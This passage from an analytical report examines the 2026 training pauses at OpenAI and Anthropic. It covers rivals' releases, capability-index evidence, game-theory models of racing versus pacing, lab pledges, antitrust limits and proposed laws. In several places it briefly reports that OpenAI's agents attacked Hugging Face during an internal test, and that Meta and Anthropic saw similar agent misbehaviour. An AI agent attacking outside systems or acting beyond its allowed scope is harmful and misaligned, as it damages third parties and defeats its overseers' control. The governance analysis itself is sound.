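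Brief interruptions are also now part of normal work at both companies. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a similar tool.

### What rivals did in the same weeks

Other labs continued to release models throughout the pauses, and so did the two labs that had paused.

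| Date | Release | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Had restarted its largest RL run four days earlier |
| By early September | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Two days into its 11-day pause |
| 30 September | A first look at Gemini 4 (Google), with limited access | Restarted training the next day |

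None of these releases looks like a response to OpenAI's pauses. A lab takes months to train and test a leading model, so work on all four must have begun well before the pauses. Opus 5.5, for example, came out two days after OpenAI stopped training. At most, a rival could have launched a nearly finished model early, and no lab is known to have done so.

Rivals also had little chance to react during the summer pauses. OpenAI told Axios in early August that it had paused some work, but it didn't announce the two-week training halt until 18 August, when the halt was apparently over. Anthropic disclosed its paused environments on 31 August, when most of its RL was running again. A rival can't speed up in response to a pause it doesn't know about, although it may hear rumours. The summer pauses therefore provide very little evidence about the "extra effort" term in the accounting.

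The September pause was a slightly better test. OpenAI announced it within days, and most of Anthropic's training had resumed by then, so only OpenAI was holding back. But an 11-day pause gives rivals little reason to change plans they made months earlier, especially since the models of racing labs suggest that labs respond mainly to slowdowns they expect to last.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a more visible effect, at least on OpenAI's own releases. OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, between about two and a half and six and a half weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on the day in October that OpenAI had in mind. By then, GPT-6 Astra trailed models from both Anthropic and Google on one widely used index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives these scores, with the two Astra scores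 worked out from the differences it reports:

| Model | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | about 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about 57 |

Holding GPT-6.1 Astra back probably made no difference to the public frontier on Artificial Analysis's index. In early September, Artificial Analysis had ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed a large improvement to become the best model that people could buy. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, ranked below Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra, so holding it back didn't necessarily slow research on the next model either.

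xAI might have seemed well placed to gain from the pauses, since it had more chips than it could use. But it was renting many of them to Anthropic and Google, which doesn't suggest a sudden attempt to catch up. Chinese labs could not have taken OpenAI's place at the frontier within a few weeks either, as the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were still months behind.

The leaders of both paused labs publicly discussed slowing down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns, according to Business Today. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry coordinated its pace in a way outsiders could verify, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in a September essay. These statements don't show what the labs did with their chips. Pachocki had also spoken in August of an urgent need to prepare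 for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He evidently didn't expect OpenAI's restraint to hold off such models for long.

### Staff and customers

Nobody has reported that a researcher left OpenAI or Anthropic because of the pauses, or that a rival began a hiring drive to take advantage of them. Several people who worked on safety or ethics at OpenAI left around that time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, but doesn't say they left because of the slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought the labs were moving too fast.

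This fits the idea that a short pause lets a lab keep its team, because people who disagree with a two-week halt can wait for it to end. Thompson and Chen's theory of spinouts, in which managers leave to continue work their employer has given up, would apply better to a halt that looked permanent.

Customers don't seem to have left OpenAI either. It was turning away new Pro subscribers in September, and competition from Astra was one reason Anthropic grew more slowly that quarter, so some business may have moved to OpenAI even though its pause was more widely publicised. This is probably because customers judge a lab by the models it sells, and OpenAI released a better one between its two training halts.

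### Progress after the pauses

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but kept its stricter rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it now asks for stronger evidence of safe behavior throughout training, and that its requirements slow model releases. It also trains its frontier models without access to the live internet.

By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra for roughly 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI made this big improvement in the 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, even though it had stopped RL on its most capable models for 11 days of that time.

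GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The rating concerns how much a model could help with AI research. If GPT-6.2 Astra makes OpenAI's researchers much more productive, the company could recover a few lost weeks fairly quickly. Its rivals would gain less from the model, since they would have only the access OpenAI sells them.

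A cut in training can take months to affect released models. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, but that run was for later versions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, on more than 100,000 chips. Astra's strength is therefore weak evidence about how much progress OpenAI lost to the August hold. GPT-6.2 Astra could have come from the delayed run, but later models may show more of the effect.

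Progress was at least as fast as usual before the pauses could have had much influence. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, from early summer, at 162. OpenAI therefore gained four points over the summer, compared with about three at the usual rate of 14 or 15 points a year.

The frontier kept advancing after the pauses. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places on the index by November. The best score had to reach about 169 by mid-November to stay on trend, three points above GPT-6 Astra's score. A best score of 167 would put the frontier about seven weeks behind trend.

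Even a shortfall of that size could be noise. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 was ten points wide, whereas 25 days of progress at the usual rate is only about one point. Epoch AI's revisions can also be that large. For example, it scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September and later at 166. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that gives better estimates of the uncertainty, but scores published before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

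Different indexes also score the same models differently. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis scored it the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1, in a comparison that Willison quotes. On Epoch AI's index, Astra was four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and two above Fable 5.1. So in early September, OpenAI was either the leading lab or clearly behind Anthropic, depending on the index.

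Each model's score has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a pause would have to hold the frontier back by more than four months to show clearly in one score. A short pause by one lab could not do that while several others were close behind. The index results are therefore compatible with an offset share of zero, meaning nobody made up for OpenAI's lost work, and with a share of one, meaning others made up for all of it.

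### What a better test would need

The events of summer 2026 are weak evidence of how one lab affects the others, because several labs faced the same pressures. Meta also disclosed that its AI agents had misbehaved. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and on 10 August he threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. If Meta became more cautious that month, it may have been copying OpenAI, but it could just as easily have been worried about Congress or its own models.

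A clearer test would be a pause of at least several months at one lab, announced at the start, while no other lab had a similar reason to stop. Researchers would then need four kinds of data, from before the pause as well as during it:

- **Research compute.** Weekly figures for the chips each lab used for training, experiments, safety work and customers would show both the direct loss and any extra effort by rivals.
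- **Planned release dates.** If rivals had recorded their plans before the pause, researchers could see whether they brought any launches forward.
- **Job moves.** Monthly counts of researchers moving between labs would show whether departures rose, and where people went.
- **Customer spending.** Payments from the same businesses to each lab would show who switched and how soon.

The compute figures would be the most valuable, but they would need careful interpretation because every lab is growing. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it has about 4% more after 11 days even if it does not react to its rival's pause. The share of its compute used for research would be a better guide to its reaction than its total compute.

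Labs keep most of these figures secret, but outsiders have begun to get closer access for other purposes. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reviewers with similar access to several labs could record how each one used its chips before, during and after a pause, and publish only the changes.

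## Effects on caution at the frontier and on agreements to slow down

The pauses of 2026 probably delayed AI progress by days, not weeks, but a slowdown at one lab can also put a less careful lab in the lead, and it can raise or lower the chance that all the labs agree to slow down.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the company's reasons for not stopping on its own. Anthropic accepts that slowing AI down would probably be good if it gave people more time to deal with the consequences, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. A single lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less than a joint pause, because another lab would take the lead and the wider public deliberation that is missing now would still not happen.

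Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals were doing. Anthropic then dropped that pledge, so its restraint now depends partly on what they do.

How much it matters which lab leads depends on how different the labs are. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, by Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith, gives an example with two rival countries. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the safer country rushes ahead and builds superhuman AI first, and 60% if the other does. If two labs carried these same risks and were equally likely to finish first, the overall risk would be 55%. If the safer lab paused and its chance of finishing first fell to 40%, the overall risk would rise to 56%.

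The pause adds a percentage point of risk by changing the front-runner. It would still reduce risk on balance if it also led both labs to take precautions that cut each one's risk by more than a point. If the labs were equally dangerous, changing the front-runner would add no risk.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the labs differ in caution. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns against treating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This suggests that the labs may differ less than they would have to for Anthropic's argument to hold.

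A careful leader could make a difference in cases where a few more months of testing would decide whether AI stays under control. One participant in an online debate about Anthropic's position overlooked these cases when doubting that it matters which company leads. The participant argued that if a clever enough AI can work out how to keep AI under control, any leader will use it for that, because no company wants to lose control of its own models, and that if the problem is much harder, every leader will fail.

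### A pause as a signal

The same participant thought that Anthropic had ignored how people would react if it stopped improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders check. Because the halt would cost Anthropic money, people would have good reason to believe that it was worried. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under pressure to follow, and Chinese labs could not catch up by much in so short a time. A small precedent came in April 2026, when the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute after Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities.

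A signal of this kind is credible only if a lab that didn't believe in the danger would lose too much by sending it. It would therefore be more credible from a leading lab than from one that had fallen behind and had little to lose.

Another participant replied that a lab can do this only once, and that the chance of starting a worldwide pause is very low. If nobody follows, the lab has given up its lead, and a second halt would attract less attention and matter less to its rivals.

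OpenAI showed that short pauses can be repeated, but there is little evidence that they worked as signals. When Amodei explained why he now wanted the industry to slow down, he cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build AI, not OpenAI's decision to stop training. The attack would have been alarming even if OpenAI had kept training.

Whether a pause spreads depends on how many other labs each lab needs to see stop first. Suppose one of five labs stops without waiting for any other, a second will stop once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on. The first lab's pause then leads all five to stop. If the second lab also waits for two others, no other lab stops. Anthropic expects to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same, which would make it the last to stop if the condition covers all of them.

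According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A lab's lead usually lasts only about seven weeks, so even this delay could affect which lab leads next.

### When the least cautious lab slows down

Anthropic's argument also implies that a slowdown at the least careful lab would reduce risk. In the example with two labs, if the more dangerous lab's chance of finishing first falls from 50% to 40%, the overall risk falls from 55% to 54%. The safer lab can also take more time, because its rival is further behind.

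Such a slowdown could make AI safer even with an offset share close to one, provided that the people and chips go to more careful labs. xAI's transfer of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic might be an example, but only if Anthropic is more careful than xAI, which is hard to check. One commenter noted that the safety organisation METR had published no evaluation of any Grok model after Grok 4. Another replied that xAI might have taken part in a test with confidential results.

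A lab that doesn't believe AI is dangerous is unlikely to pause by choice. It would pause only if it lost money or staff, or if a government restrained it. If it ran short of money, it might cut safety testing first.

### How many labs have to agree

A leading lab can slow down without falling behind only until its lead runs out. Carlsmith calls using up a lead this way "burning a lead". Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk, but no lab has a lead that long, so a delay of that length would require an agreement.

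An agreement among the leading American labs to slow down would give them more time than any one of them could gain by slowing down alone, because they would only need to stay ahead of developers outside the agreement. The best open-weight models were four to six months behind the frontier in early 2026, and outsiders who relied on copying would take longer than that to catch up. But a strong new lab that refused to join could make this time much shorter.

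More members also make an agreement more fragile. If each lab has a 90% chance of keeping its word for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that every member does so falls quickly:

| Labs in the agreement | Chance that all of them keep to it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

Real labs would not decide independently, because one lab's breach would give the others a reason to leave the agreement. In Gan's model, each lab also demands a bigger gain in safety before it will accept a delay when there are more labs. The collapse of one lab could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, while a wave of successful spinouts could make it harder. A badly handled slowdown could also make other labs lose trust in safety researchers, as some people feared after OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman.

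Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to a game in which both players would be better off cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the position may be less hopeless. In his example, a country that expects its rival to hold back would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% by rushing, so it may well prefer to hold back too.

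A game like this, known as a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes. Everyone holds back if they expect the others to, and everyone races if they don't. A lab that keeps saying its rivals will never slow down can help make that true. Carlsmith adds that some developers may not believe in the danger at all and would race whatever they expected the others to do.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

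The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows when each outcome is possible. Each firm's speed ranges from zero, a complete pause, to one, full speed. The highest safe level of capability rises at a steady speed *g*, between zero and one, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is at or below this threshold. Above it, there is always some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and a pause doesn't remove this danger until the threshold catches up.

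A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it alone develops AI at full speed, and shrink at a lower rate β when only its rival does. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both instead keep level with the safety threshold, each develops AI at a fraction *g* of full speed, and its profits grow at *g*(α − β).

The firms' behavior depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a yearly rate. The last column below uses invented values of 60% a year for α, 40% a year for β and one half for *g*, and treats the danger as the same at any distance above the threshold.

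| Danger of racing | Possible outcomes | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | Only racing | Below 10% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 10% to 30% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*) × α | Only pacing | Above 30% a year |

Under pacing, a leader that is not too far above the threshold eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safe, both advance as fast as the threshold rises. The word "only" applies to the choice between these two patterns, since there may be others.

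When the danger is below 10% a year, both firms earn more by racing than by holding back together, so a promise to hold back would not last. Between 10% and 30%, both would prefer to hold back together, even though this lowers each firm's growth by 10 percentage points a year. But a firm that holds back while its rival races loses 30 points of growth, so it will race if it expects its rival to. Above 30%, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing.

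In the middle range, the outcome of a pause can depend on how the follower responds. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows to the speed of the safety threshold while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows too, both firms stay safe permanently. If it keeps racing, the leader has lost its lead and gained only a short period of safety, which leaves it about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would merely change the front-runner fits the second case but is too pessimistic for the first.

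The firms must also find the wait worthwhile. Suppose the danger is 20% a year and they discount future profits at 30% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms that were past the threshold would stop racing only if safety could catch up within about 19 months.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing would become possible at a danger of 8% a year instead of 10%, and racing would stop being stable at 24% instead of 30%. A paused lab that published useful safety research could therefore make it easier for its rivals to hold back.

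The model assumes both firms agree about the danger, but real labs may not. One lab might put the risk at 5% a year and see no reason to slow down, while another might put it at 35% and want to slow down regardless of what its rivals did.

### Models that rivals can't see

In the analysis so far, each firm could see exactly how capable the other's AI was. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can then race in secret, and its rival finds out only when the models are released. If the secret race lasts six months and *g* is one half, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and it keeps this lead if both firms then race.

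The table shows the longest delay at which restraint can still last in the example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula with future profits again discounted at 30% a year.

| Danger of racing | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 3 months |
| 12% a year | 6 months |
| 15% a year | 15 months |
| 20% a year | 35 months |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. When the danger is above 30% a year, restraint can continue however long the delay, though racing also remains possible once models are hidden.

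Holding models back from release could make an agreement to slow down harder to sustain, even if it protected the public, because rivals know less about what they would be racing against the longer those models stay private. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Outside evaluators working inside a lab could reduce the problem by telling rivals sooner if the lab broke an agreement.

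Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that hidden AI is harmless until its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so this assumption makes secrecy look safer than it is.

### The employees' letter and the labs' pledges

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. It does not ask any lab to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political climate. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

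The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed. New labs may make an agreement harder by adding members, but at least some of their leaders seem to want one.

Schulman said he signed partly because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in a stag hunt because people are more willing to hold back if they know that others are thinking about it too. But most signatories can't commit their employers to anything, and even a chief executive who signs the letter isn't promising any particular action.

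Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training altogether. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
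3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. On 29 September, several labs also signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

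| Pledge | What it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Slowing down or pausing | Others near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Access for outside evaluators | None |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee | None, but nothing enforces it |

Only Anthropic's June pledge concerns the speed of AI development, and the other labs have not met its condition. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the controls in the accord, none of which limits how fast a lab may develop AI.

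In theory, conditional pledges can work without a law. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each firm can promise to hold back as long as the other does, and to race forever after any breach. The threat is believable because racing would be a firm's best response to a rival that races. The labs' actual pledges are much vaguer. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It also warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

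Governments have been less open to a slowdown than the labs. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* accused Amodei, with some grounds, of trying to hold back Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Those restrictions would give American labs more room to slow down, but they may also make China less willing to join an agreement.

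### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

In the United States, a lab can lawfully pause on its own, but an agreement with its competitors to pause could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them.

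Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause in this way, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The risk depends on how they arrange it:

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who can order pauses | Intermediate, since one lab's failed test can still stop another lab's work |
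| The labs sign a formal agreement with one another | High |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more likely to last. They would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Citing safety might not protect the labs in court. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic. But a lab's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

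The labs could try to avoid an agreement by watching one another and pausing separately. In a 1993 case, the Supreme Court said that companies don't break the law merely by matching one another's prices without an agreement. One online commenter, who isn't a lawyer, suggested that courts should treat matching pauses no more harshly. But such pauses would be hard to verify, and a lab that publicly promised to pause if others did might still face a claim that it had made an agreement.

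Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The allegation doesn't show that an agreement existed, but it could make the companies more careful about discussing one.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from competition.

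Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former officials think existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any lab with a specific concern. Guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, and labs could probably exchange similar warnings about dangerous AI behaviour. But that guidance doesn't settle whether labs may agree on release dates or the pace of development. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection.

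### The turn towards legislation

A law requiring every frontier lab to stop under the same conditions would largely remove the antitrust problem, as Felstead points out, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind labs that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. The US government has already shown that it can hold models back. In the summer of 2026, it forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune.

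The labs' leaders went further on 30 November. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei published a second essay calling for compulsory risk assessments and audits, and for government power to block training or releases. He also suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold.

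If one lab adopted Amodei's waiting period alone, it might well lose its place, because the wait is longer than a typical lead lasts. If every lab had to wait, their order could stay much the same. The delay to progress would probably be shorter than the wait, since researchers could keep working with older models.

Under a shared limit, the leader would reach it first and have to stop while the others caught up, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. Followers might accept this more readily than a rule that kept them behind. The leader would have more to lose, particularly if proving its safeguards took a long time.

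Karpf (2026) had already objected in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's newer plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs could absorb the cost of audits and evaluators, but businesses building many small models could not.

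By early December, none of these proposals had become law. Exempting small models would meet part of Sacks' objection but would also leave more developers outside the common rule. If those developers' models became powerful enough, the labs covered by the rule could not wait as long.
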